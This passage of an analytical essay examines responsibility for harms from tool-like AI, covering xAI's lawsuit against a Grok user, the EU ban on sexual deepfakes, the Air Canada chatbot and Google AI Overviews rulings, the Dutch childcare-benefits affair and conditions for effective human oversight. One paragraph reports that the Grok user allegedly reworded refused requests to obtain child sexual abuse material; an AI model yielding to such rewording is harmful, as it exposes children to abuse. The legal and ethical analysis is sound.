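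The maker is not necessarily to blame just because it could have prevented the harm most easily. The people in the photographs might have prevented the misuse without any effort by never putting a picture of themselves online, and it would be outrageous to blame them for not doing so. Blame also depends on what someone knew and what they owed to others. A maker that had no reason to expect the misuse, or did not know that a suitable filter existed, might be blameless even if it could have prevented the harm most easily.

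The calculation is better suited to deciding who should have a duty to prevent future harm. It can support blame indirectly, since a maker that knows about a serious risk and refuses a cheap, accurate safeguard needs a good reason. The law may also make a maker pay for harm without blaming it, as it sometimes does with defective products.

### Usage terms and account monitoring

AI companies usually ask users to accept terms of service before using a system. These terms commonly forbid illegal uses, make users responsible for what they do with outputs, and allow the company to suspend accounts. Some also require the user to reimburse the company if a third party sues it, or to bring any dispute in a particular court.

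In July 2026, xAI invoked its terms in a lawsuit against a Grok user, a South Carolina man who already faced criminal charges. According to IBTimes UK's *xAI Sues Grok User Already Charged with CSAM*, the company alleged that he had created false accounts and used Grok to make or attempt to make child sexual abuse material. Grok reportedly refused some of his requests, which he then reworded and resubmitted. The company asked a Texas court for damages and a permanent ban on his use of its services. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) discusses the case alongside suits claiming that xAI itself is responsible.

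xAI says that its monitoring systems detected the activity and that it sent reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which led to an investigation and an arrest. If the allegations are true, the suspect's attempts to get round the refusals make him more blameworthy and show that xAI had some protection in place. But the monitoring was less effective at stopping him promptly than at identifying him, since the alleged misuse continued for about ten weeks.

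The company's complaint also lists 52,222 suspended accounts, 73,604 reports to the centre and at least 244 arrests for 2026 up to the time of the suit, according to a Reuters report relayed in 凤凰网科技's *AI公司罕见起诉用户，马斯克xAI控告Grok使用者制作儿童不雅内容* (2026). That is roughly one arrest for every 300 reports, which gives little support to the assumption that almost every offender expects to be caught. The ratio doesn't measure an offender's chance of being caught, however, because one person can generate many reports and arrests take time.

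Terms bind users only if they have agreed to them. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that in August 2026 a Californian federal judge ruled that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms. On 22 October, another judge reached a similar conclusion about the sign-up page in a dispute over subscriptions, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026). xAI therefore could not force either dispute into the forum its terms prescribed. Neither ruling was about responsibility for images, but a company that cannot use its terms to choose where a dispute is heard may also struggle to use them to shift costs to users.

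Many victims never agreed to the maker's terms, so a stranger who uploads a woman's photograph and promises to take responsibility doesn't remove any claim she has against the maker. It is more complicated if the victim also has an account. Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York (*St. Clair v. X.AI*) over sexually explicit images that she says Grok generated of her. The company responded by suing her in Texas, arguing that its terms required her to bring the case there.

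On 20 October 2026, a Texas judge refused to dismiss xAI's suit against Ashley St. Clair (Clough, 2026, *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit*). In November, St. Clair opposed a ruling for xAI without a trial, arguing that she had never signed the contract (Brewer, 2026, *Ashley St. Clair Says Summary Judgment Improper In XAI Suit*). The Texas dispute is about where she may sue and does not settle whether xAI wronged her. In a separate case in California, women are suing over sexualised images that Grok made of them, and a judge there declined to pause the case or send it to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*).

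Even terms that bind the user can't transfer moral responsibility. If two companies agree that one will pay for any accident the other causes, that changes who pays but not who was careless. Terms do have some moral effect, because users have less excuse for not knowing what is forbidden when the rules are clear. But a maker that specifically forbids sexualised images of real people has also shown that it foresaw them. If it then does little to enforce the rule, the terms strengthen the case against it.

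### Ofcom's investigation and the EU ban

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026. Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, published that October, says that it had gathered its evidence and would now decide whether X had complied with its legal duties. It had examined how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it and how X's moderators responded. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to think X broke the rules, it must issue a provisional view and let X respond before making a final decision. The maximum fine under the Online Safety Act is £18 million or 10% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, according to Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures*.

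These duties concern X as a place where people share content, and apply only partly to Grok's maker. Ofcom said it could not investigate how the separate Grok service created illegal images, because of gaps in how the Act covers chatbots. Britain's law gave Ofcom more power over the publication of an image than over the system that made it, although xAI did restrict the separate service after discussions with Ofcom.

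*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* has since amended the EU's AI Act to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It also covers video and audio, and it sets different tests for makers and users.

A maker breaks the rule by supplying a system intended for such material. It can also break the rule with a general-purpose system if three things are true:

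- The system's design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- A user can obtain it without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

Under the regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, allowing for foreseeable attempts to get round them. Possible measures include cleaning the training data, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. The regulation distinguishes makers that release open-source models from those that keep control through a website or platform, which may need to follow up and report misuse. What counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the maker distributed the system.

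The AI Act uses "deployer" for a person or organisation that uses a system, not only for an organisation whose staff use it. A deployer breaks the new rule only by using a system in order to make the banned material. Someone who uses a poorly protected system to make lawful pictures does not break the rule, even if the system accidentally produces a banned image. However, the definition excludes purely personal use, so prosecutors will often need ordinary criminal law to deal with a private person who makes banned images at home.

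The EU has thus rejected the intervening-agent principle for this kind of misuse. A maker can't escape the ban by pointing out that a user deliberately requested the image, nor can a professional user escape it by blaming the maker for not blocking the request. The EU has also accepted part of the argument for leaving the technology alone, by letting makers develop the technical ability to generate images and requiring only safeguards that are reasonable for the particular system.

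Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, said in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that he had wanted to tackle the technology rather than reprimand platforms. The law professor Philipp Hacker expects the ban to make such images harder to produce and to push large companies to think more about safeguards. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that the limit is the higher figure for most companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized firms.

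Enforcement has started unevenly. On the ban's first day, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services, and it opened draft guidelines for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). But UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports that the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU still accessible that day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce the AI Act.

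Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced those it already had. The Digital Services Act, an earlier EU law, required X to identify and reduce the risks of its service, and the Commission's investigation into Grok under that law was still open when the ban took effect.

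## Responsibility inside organisations that deploy AI

When an employee uses a tool-like system at work, it usually serves the employer's purpose. Suppose an insurance company buys a program that reads customers' claims and drafts replies, which a clerk approves. The program overlooks a clause that covers burst pipes, and the clerk approves a letter refusing to pay for one. The clerk is the user, but the insurer has refused the claim. If people who act through a tool have acted themselves, so has a company that settles claims through a program and a clerk.

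### Who chose the system and who set the pace

An operations director chose the program, and a team leader then set the clerk a target of 90 letters a day. The company's owners gain from the wages the program saves.

Checking one letter against the customer's policy takes about ten minutes, so checking 90 takes 15 hours, twice the clerk's seven-and-a-half-hour day. Whoever set the target decided, perhaps without noticing, that at least half of the letters would go out without a proper check.

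An impossible target reduces the clerk's blame but does not remove it. She could check the refusals before the routine acknowledgements and tell her team leader that the target is impossible. If she does both and the team leader orders her to carry on, most of the blame for the unchecked letters moves to the team leader. If she approves everything unread and says nothing, she keeps a good deal of it. The target would also be a poor excuse for approving a refusal she knew was wrong.

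Under Learned Hand's formula, a precaution is due when its burden is less than the expected loss it would prevent. The formula gives different answers for the clerk and her employer because their burdens differ. The ten minutes she needs to check a letter cost the company about £3. If one letter in 50 contains an error that costs a customer £1,000, the expected loss is £20 per letter, so the company should pay for the check. But the clerk might lose her job if she made that check on every letter.

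The owners are not to blame merely because they benefit from the savings. But the savings give the company a reason not to ask how many letters are wrong, and it seems fair that whoever keeps the savings should also pay for the mistakes.

### The problem of many hands

The American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article. Because many people contribute to a government's decisions, he wrote, it is difficult even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. Companies have the same problem. The insurer's director may have relied on the supplier's tests, which used simpler policies. The team leader assumed that a program the director had approved would rarely be wrong. A technician removed the policy text from the clerk's screen to make it load faster, thinking the clerk had another way to see the text. Each of them helped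 cause the wrong refusal, but none had enough knowledge or control to deserve full blame for it.

Often several people are somewhat at fault, as in the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster, even when an outsider might conclude that nobody is to blame. The director could have asked which policies the supplier had tested, and the technician could have asked the clerk what she needed to see. These modest failings can look too small to account for the harm when thousands of customers lose money. But several minor faults can together cause serious harm, so the seriousness of the harm doesn't show that any one fault was major.

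When assigning responsibility, Thompson preferred to ask what each official contributed and could have foreseen. He rejected automatically blaming whoever is at the top, even if that person could not have known what was happening below. He also rejected blaming the whole group, because that fails to distinguish the people who caused the harm from those who tried to stop it. He doubted the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing. If the technician had refused to remove the policy text, a colleague might have removed it, but the technician would have had no part in it.

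In a later article (2014), Thompson put more weight on responsibility for how an organisation is designed. Somebody at the insurer has the power to decide who tests new software and who hears about complaints. That person can be at fault for failing to assign these tasks, even if they never saw any of the letters.

### The moral crumple zone

When many people contributed to an accident, investigators may blame the person nearest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that in a highly automated system, a human operator with little control may absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

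One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A lamp in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only whether the electrical command to close it had been sent. The operators misread the situation and wrongly cut back the emergency cooling, but the control panel's designers had made that mistake much easier to make.

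A more recent case shows that an operator in this position can also be seriously at fault. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. US accident investigators named her inattention as the probable cause. They also criticised how Uber assessed risks and oversaw its drivers. Uber had earlier reduced the staff in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, which settled with Herzberg's family. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

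The car was not a tool-like system, and the insurer's clerk has more control than Vasquez had, since no letter goes out until the clerk approves it. But her approval also makes her easy to blame. The computer records her name and the time beside every letter, while the decision to set the target at 90 may have been made aloud in a meeting and never written down.

Elish's idea can be misused to excuse any operator who worked with a machine. Judging whether the clerk is a crumple zone requires comparing the blame she receives with the time, information and authority she had. The High Court in London made roughly this comparison in *Ayinde* when it cleared the law centre's paralegal.

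### Attaching responsibility to roles

One remedy is to decide in advance who must answer for each part of the work. IT Brew's *Who’s accountable when there’s an AI disaster?* describes a scheme from Nathan Olson, a manager at the consultancy Baker Tilly. In it, the department that wants the system answers for its outputs and for reviewing them. The IT department answers for safe use and data protection, and the legal and risk teams make sure everyone follows the rules. Olson thinks AI problems usually start with "unclear ownership and human over-trust".

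This would have helped the insurer, where the director, the team leader and the technician each assumed that someone else had considered the risk. A person named as responsible for testing cannot excuse a failure to test by saying they thought the supplier had done it.

Assigning roles can also create new crumple zones. If the insurer appoints the clerk as "owner of output quality" but keeps the target at 90, it makes her answerable for errors without giving her the means to prevent them. A duty is fair only if the person who has it can get the information, time and authority to perform it. An employer that withholds these is partly responsible when the employee fails.

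### Holding the organisation itself responsible

Another remedy is to hold the organisation itself responsible. The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can be a moral person because it makes decisions by its own procedure, with rules for who decides what and what counts as company policy. A company can therefore have reasons for acting that no employee personally has.

Christian List and Philip Pettit develop this thought in *Group Agency* (2011) with a puzzle about voting. Suppose three managers agree that the insurer will use its program for refusals only if the program is accurate enough, staff have time to check it, and customers can easily appeal. They vote as follows:

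| | Accurate enough? | Time to check? | Easy to appeal? | Would use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

If the insurer follows the majority of its managers on each condition, it will use the program even though every manager thinks it shouldn't. A critic who looks only for a manager who favoured the decision won't find one, but the insurer still made the decision, and it can review its procedure, apologise and pay the customers.

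A company can be responsible in a way that software can't, because its decisions pass through people who understand criticism and can act on it. A text generator has no such people inside it.

The usual objection to collective blame is that it lets individuals off. Hannah Arendt wrote that where everyone is guilty, nobody is. A fine on the insurer comes out of its shareholders' money or its customers' premiums, while the director who ignored the test results may already have moved to a better job.

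Defenders reply that blaming the company does not reduce the director's blame. They add that holding the company responsible may help to expose individuals, because a company that must pay has a reason to find out who ignored a warning, and it has the records to do so. They are right that the director deserves no less blame, but they are optimistic about how companies behave, since a company can also pay without investigating further. Blaming the company therefore strengthens individual responsibility only if somebody goes on to examine what its members did.

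### An airline's chatbot

Organisations now also use AI systems to answer the public directly. Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral. It told him he could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, but the airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada refused the refund, and he took the company to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

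Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", according to Business Law Today, but said that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. It also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". These words are Rivers's summary of the airline's position, though people often quote them as the airline's own. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and answered that the chatbot was simply part of the website. Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, identifies the paragraph containing this answer as one of the decision's two key passages.

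The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had caused his loss. The lawyer Kirsten Thompson reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (2024) that it awarded him $650.88 in damages. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as a small step from earlier law about pre-programmed automated tools. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. Rivers used the view of the chatbot as a tool to hold the deployer responsible. If the chatbot is only part of the website, only the airline can be responsible for what it tells customers.

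Moffatt was both the user and the victim. Applying the rule "the user is responsible" to him would mean saying that he should have checked one page of the airline's website against another.

### Google's AI Overviews

On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich considered a similar defence (LG München I, 2026). Google's search engine displays "AI Overviews", which are summaries written by a language model, above the ordinary results. When someone searched for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of dubious practices. It connected the publisher with other companies, although none of the linked pages did so. The publisher and a related firm complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online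 form, which they then used. Eight days after the first complaint, a search still produced much the same accusations.

Under German law, someone who makes an unlawful statement is directly liable for it, while someone who only helps others find it is indirectly liable. A search engine that only helps people find such statements normally has to act only after learning of an obvious violation. The court treated Google as directly liable because the overview had its own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared in none of its sources, and because only Google could influence the algorithms that produced it.

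The court also explained why the leniency that search engines enjoy did not apply. People could hardly use the internet without search engines, but they can manage without overviews, because the links are still there. Google can also compare its own summary with the pages it is based on, whereas it cannot easily investigate whether a stranger's website is truthful.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but held that whoever makes a statement is responsible for it even if readers could disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read nothing else. The overview was complete in itself and gave no sign that it might be unreliable. The judges added that an overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

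Even if users had checked the overview, that would have done little for the publisher, whose reputation suffers whenever somebody believes it. The court noted that the publisher could not sue the owners of the linked websites either, since they had never made the accusations. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, victims of less obvious ones might have no remedy.

The ruling was an interim injunction ordering Google to stop repeating the claims. Such an order requires no fault, so it doesn't show that Google was careless, let alone morally to blame. The court also left open whether Google's duty to examine an overview begins only when somebody complains, because somebody had complained in this case. A Hamburg court set that limit in an order of September 2025. According to etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026), it attributed an overview to Google but held the company liable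 only for failing to react once the victim shows that a statement is false.

CNA's *Google to challenge German ruling* reports that Google said it would appeal, calling the mistakes "specific and narrow errors". According to Xataka's *Alemania pone en aprietos el Modo IA de Google*, the parties settled out of court before the appeal was decided, and neither would say whether the settlement included a payment.

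Other German courts have since reached different conclusions. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* describes an order of 24 September 2026 in which a court in Aachen followed the Munich reasoning. Google's AI Mode had attributed another man's criminal case to a local doctor, and Google had refused to act on the doctor's complaint. In June, however, a Berlin court treated overviews as a new kind of search result and ruled against a perfume company (LG Berlin II, 2026). The company had objected to overviews that named its brands beside links to cheaper imitations, and argued that Google profited because some sellers of the imitations also bought advertising from Google.

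The Berlin overview had accurately repeated other websites, so the two results are compatible even though the courts describe the product differently. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that a court in Hamm has allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court in a related unfair competition case, and that appeal may settle the question.

### Whether a company's AI is like its staff

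In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders generalise from the Munich ruling, arguing that the law should treat an AI system as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for inaccuracies in those summaries, and a contract that an employee signs in the company's name binds the company. If using AI removed these obligations, companies would have a reason to replace their writers, lawyers and doctors with cheaper systems that also free them from liability.

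This argument about incentives is persuasive, and it doesn't require believing that software is a moral agent. Rivers reached the same result by calling a chatbot part of a website. But the comparison with staff doesn't determine how strict the rule should be. Moffatt won because Air Canada had been careless, whereas the Munich publisher did not have to show fault. Employers, too, are sometimes liable only if somebody was negligent.

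Schneier and Sanders accept that liability could make some AI services unprofitable. They cite tests in which about 10% of AI overviews contained mistakes, and calculate that, at more than five trillion searches a year, this would produce 16,000 faulty summaries every second. The true figure is lower because not every search produces an overview, and they acknowledge that most of the errors are harmless. Neither German approach would make Google pay for every error, which would be excessive. Both cover false statements that damage somebody, and the Hamburg version lets the company correct them first.

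### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

A government's misuse of software can do far more damage than a false search result, and it can involve even more people. During the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents who received a childcare allowance as fraudsters or demanded crushing repayments from them. It interpreted the law to mean that a parent who could not document a small part of the costs had to repay the allowance for the whole year. A parent who had received €10,000 and was missing receipts for €300 could have to repay the full €10,000.

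From 2013 the authority also used a risk classification model, a program that learned from earlier cases to score applications for the likelihood of errors. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. For part of that time, one indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The model was tool-like, since it only produced a score, and the official who opened the file was its user. But Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that this official received no explanation of why a score was high, and so could check the parent's documents but not the basis for the score.

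Software was only one cause of the affair. People decided to demand full repayment, and they started several of the fraud investigations without the model. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020) that ministers, parliament, the tax authority and the administrative courts had all failed.

| What went wrong | Who decided it | Who answered for it |
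|---|---|---|
| A harsh law and pressure to catch fraudsters | Ministers and parliament | The government resigned in January 2021 |
| Full repayment for small errors | The tax authority, with the approval of the highest administrative court until 2019 | The state pays compensation; the court apologised in 2021 |
| Citizenship as a risk indicator | The tax authority | The data protection authority fined it €2.75 million in 2021 |
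| Decisions in individual cases | Officials and their managers | Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation |

The parents, whom the authority had accused at the start, absorbed the damage here, and no official became a moral crumple zone. Most of the later consequences fell on institutions, and taxpayers ultimately fund both the fine and the compensation. The whole cabinet resigned, including ministers who had never dealt with benefits, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next government. This supports the objection that collective blame can have very little effect on the individuals who share it.

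Thompson's method of asking what each person knew and could have done would have led further. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo warning that it had wronged parents in one large group of cases and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. The managers who received it had been told about the injustice, whatever the officials who opened the files could have known about the model.

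## What a supervisor of tool-like AI needs and owes

Nobody had given the officials in the Dutch benefits affair what they needed to catch the model's mistakes, however careful they were. Appointing a supervisor protects people only if the supervisor can do the job, and supervisors are partly responsible for making sure they can.

### What there is to supervise

The supervisor of an autonomous agent watches what it does, including whether it has started to pursue a different goal. A tool-like system has no goals of its own, so there is little conduct to watch. Its supervisor has to look at who uses it, what they use it for and what it produces.

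Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) describe an imaginary case that involves all three. A large university uses a program to score applicants for a computer science PhD based on the ranking of their last university, their grades and a test result. An employee called Unica oversees the scores and rejects everyone below a threshold, unless she finds a problem with their score. Supervising the purpose means asking whether a university should reject people because of a forecast. Supervising the outputs means asking whether a particular score is right, and supervising the people means asking whether Unica and her colleagues use the program honestly and carefully.

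Checking outputs alone will miss a lot of deliberate misuse, because a program can work correctly for somebody with bad aims. Suppose one of Unica's colleagues uses accurate scores to pick out weak applicants and sells their names to a company that ghost-writes application essays. A supervisor would notice the misuse only by asking why he keeps downloading lists of rejected applicants. Watching only the users would miss faulty outputs, since an honest clerk may pass on a biased score.

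Policymakers also define the purpose of oversight broadly. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that the OECD's AI principles present oversight as a way to prevent problems from intentional and unintentional misuse. The EU's AI Act likewise covers risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight*.

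### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main aim of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if that person meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the supervisor can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the supervisor knows enough about the situation, including what the risks are and what would reduce them.
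- **Self-control:** the supervisor can decide on any of the available courses of action and follow through.
- **Fitting intentions:** the supervisor wants to do what the role is for, which here means reducing risk while giving due weight to other interests.

The reasoning is that a person can reliably prevent a harm only if some available action would prevent it, they know about the danger and the action, they can carry the action out, and they want to. If Unica lacks one of these conditions, the kind of failure depends on which one is missing.

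Without causal power, Unica could see that a score was wrong but do nothing about it. The program might send out rejections before she had read the files, or the admissions committee might never open her notes. Sterz and colleagues call choices that only seem to make a difference "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. How much power a supervisor needs depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, but for an admissions program, the power to overrule a score and report problems to the supplier may be enough.

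Without epistemic access, Unica could overrule any score but wouldn't know which ones to overrule. In Biewer and colleagues' example there are 4,096 applicants. If she spent ten minutes on each, she would need about 683 hours, or 18 weeks of full-time work. They propose helping her with a second program, a monitor that compares each real applicant with invented ones. It searches for an invented applicant who looks similar on paper but gets a very different score. Someone must first decide how far apart two scores may be, given how similar the applicants are. The monitor then calculates:

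fairness score = (allowed difference − actual difference) ÷ allowed difference

If two applicants are so alike that their scores should be at most 5 points apart, but the program puts them 20 points apart, the fairness score is (5 − 20) ÷ 5 = −3. A negative score is a sign of unfair treatment.

Three applicants in the example get negative scores. Alexa's result is too low for her to go further, but an invented counterpart who differs only in having attended the university just below hers in the official ranking would have passed. Unica finds out that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, unlike those at the counterpart's, and uncovers possible racial discrimination. John has an average score despite getting only 13% in the test, so she rejects him. Eugene's score is also too high, but he would have reached the next round anyway. The monitor showed Unica where to look,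 but she had to find out about the universities to see what was wrong.

A negative score proves that the program broke the chosen limit. But the monitor may run out of time before it finds a comparison that reveals unfair treatment, so a positive score doesn't prove that the program treated somebody fairly. Biewer and colleagues also regard the choice of suitable limits as an open research problem. Unica therefore still has reason to read some of the other 4,093 files.

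Without self-control, Unica would know what to do but fail to do it. She might be too tired to concentrate, or the work might be so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it. Paying attention is even harder when the program is reliable. If it has been right for months, it is reasonable to turn to other tasks, and people can develop what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness".

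Without fitting intentions, Unica could do active harm. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist supervisor who deliberately overrules the program when it ranks people of colour highly. Ordinary pressures can also distort a supervisor's intentions. If Unica has to file a report every time she overrules a score, she may accept scores she thinks are wrong. Someone who both selects candidates and guards against unfairness may find that the two jobs conflict.

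### When a supervisor is responsible

Sterz and colleagues hold that the first three conditions are enough for moral responsibility, which gives them a short formula:

effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

The racist supervisor is therefore fully responsible for the unfair rejections, and is also a terrible supervisor. But if Unica's corrections have no effect, she isn't responsible for failing to prevent a wrong rejection, whatever her job title, though others may be.

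A lack of knowledge can excuse a supervisor too. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses Herbert, a recruiter who rejects a Black woman on the advice of an accredited program, unaware that it is biased against Black women. The program gives no reasons, and Herbert has good grounds for trusting it. Kozlovski follows earlier work by Kevin Baum and colleagues in concluding that Herbert can't be held accountable for the discrimination. That seems fair to Herbert, but it leaves open whether his company should have given him a program whose advice he couldn't examine.

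A lack of self-control is a weaker excuse if the supervisor caused it. If Unica gets drunk at lunch and approves everything that afternoon, she is responsible for the mistakes in the same way as the driver with epilepsy.

Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given situation. A university can use their definition to identify what kind of thing Unica's job lacks, but not to determine whether ten minutes per file would be enough.

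### Meaningful human control

Many governments and scholars agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, but they lacked a detailed theory of what this meant. In response, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two necessary conditions for such control, which they call tracking and tracing. Researchers have since applied the idea to other fields, though *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a review of the health literature, found no consistent account of which conditions are essential.

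Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. A program that fails this condition can still give good results for a while. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, because most wolves in its training pictures were standing in snow. Unica's program might similarly respond to the prestige of an applicant's university rather than their ability to do research. This might go unnoticed until a brilliant researcher applied from an obscure college.

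Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose the supplier's engineers know that the program handles foreign grades badly but assume the university will deal with this, while the dean accepts responsibility for admissions but believes the program handles all grades well. Then nobody is likely to stop the program before foreign applicants lose their places.

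Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar case involving programmers and military commanders, which they say arguably creates a responsibility gap. The university case has no gap in the strict sense, because the engineers could have warned the dean and the dean could have asked. Tracing is more useful for preventing this kind of negligence than for showing that nobody is to blame for it.

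Sterz and colleagues assess a person in a role, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven assess a whole arrangement of people, software and procedures. Suppose Unica can't change any scores, but a well-informed engineer at the supplier looks for biased scores and corrects the program. The arrangement may then be under meaningful human control even though Unica's own oversight is ineffective. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that this approach bases control mainly on how closely a system's behaviour matches its controllers' reasons, not on a causal link between controller and system.

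They also disagree about people with bad aims. A dean might have the supplier lower the scores of applicants from universities with many Black students. The program does what he wants, and he knows how it works and that people would blame him. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while it serves bad goals. Their example is a commander who carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war. This seems hard to reconcile with their requirement that a system respond to *relevant* moral reasons, since prejudice hardly seems relevant to admissions. Sterz and colleagues would call the dean's oversight ineffective because his intentions don't fit the role.

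Fitting intentions are the more useful requirement for deliberate misuse. Meaningful human control would make it easy to identify the dean as the culprit, but it wouldn't stop him. The university also needs a supervisor who wants to prevent discrimination and has the power to overrule the dean.

Kozlovski argues that tracking faces a further problem because the relevant reasons may not determine which option is best. One applicant may have better grades and another a better test result, without either being the stronger candidate or the two being exactly equal. The program will still give them different scores, perhaps 81 and 79. Unica can't replace these with the right scores, because there aren't any. She can instead warn the committee that the order means little, so that its members make the choice themselves and can explain it.

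### What supervisors and deployers should do

The university should decide whether to use the program before deciding how to check its scores, because checking can't make up for a bad purpose. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, recommend setting explicit moral limits on where a system may operate, as well as technical ones. For example, the university could use its program to score applicants for every course, but it shouldn't if nobody has tested the program outside computer science. Deciding on such limits takes staff time and may mean giving up a saving. It doesn't intrude on users, and it can protect their privacy. If the program doesn't let staff download lists of rejected applicants, nobody has to search staff records to find out who is selling names.

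The amount of checking should match the stakes. A rejection ends an application, whereas someone who passes still has to convince the committee, so rejections deserve more attention. Suppose 3,000 of the 4,096 applicants fall below the threshold. Reading all their files at ten minutes each would take 500 hours. Unica could instead read the three files that the monitor flags, the 300 just below the threshold and a random 100 of the rest, which would take about 67 hours. But if the program wrongly rejects one in every 1,000 of the rest, her random sample has only about a 10% chance of including such a mistake:

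1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

Supervision of users should be proportionate too. A supervisor looking for misuse can begin with the number of lists each person has downloaded, and read individual requests only if the numbers look odd. This will miss a thief who downloads very little at a time, but reading everything would expose every honest colleague to scrutiny. For a program that drafts birthday greetings, even counting downloads would be excessive.

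Supervisors need time, training and authority, and the deployer has to provide them. If the university wants 67 hours of checks, it has to free 67 hours of Unica's time. Her training could include deliberate errors, since Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people who encounter a system's mistakes in training can get better at spotting them.

In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) argue that supervisors should practise moral judgement as well as procedures. They ran pilot workshops with a company, a team of AI researchers and a group of students. Each participant wrote down the most important risk in an AI scenario and read it aloud without further comment, while the others took notes. Such exercises are fairly cheap, but the studies were preliminary and are weak evidence that the training would help Unica stop a dishonest colleague.

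If the monitor finds many problems or a worrying pattern, Biewer and colleagues recommend suspending the program until somebody knows the cause. A false alarm could hold up thousands of applications, so the university could let Unica pause the program immediately but require a senior colleague to confirm the decision within a day. Unica can have this power without access to everything her colleagues type.

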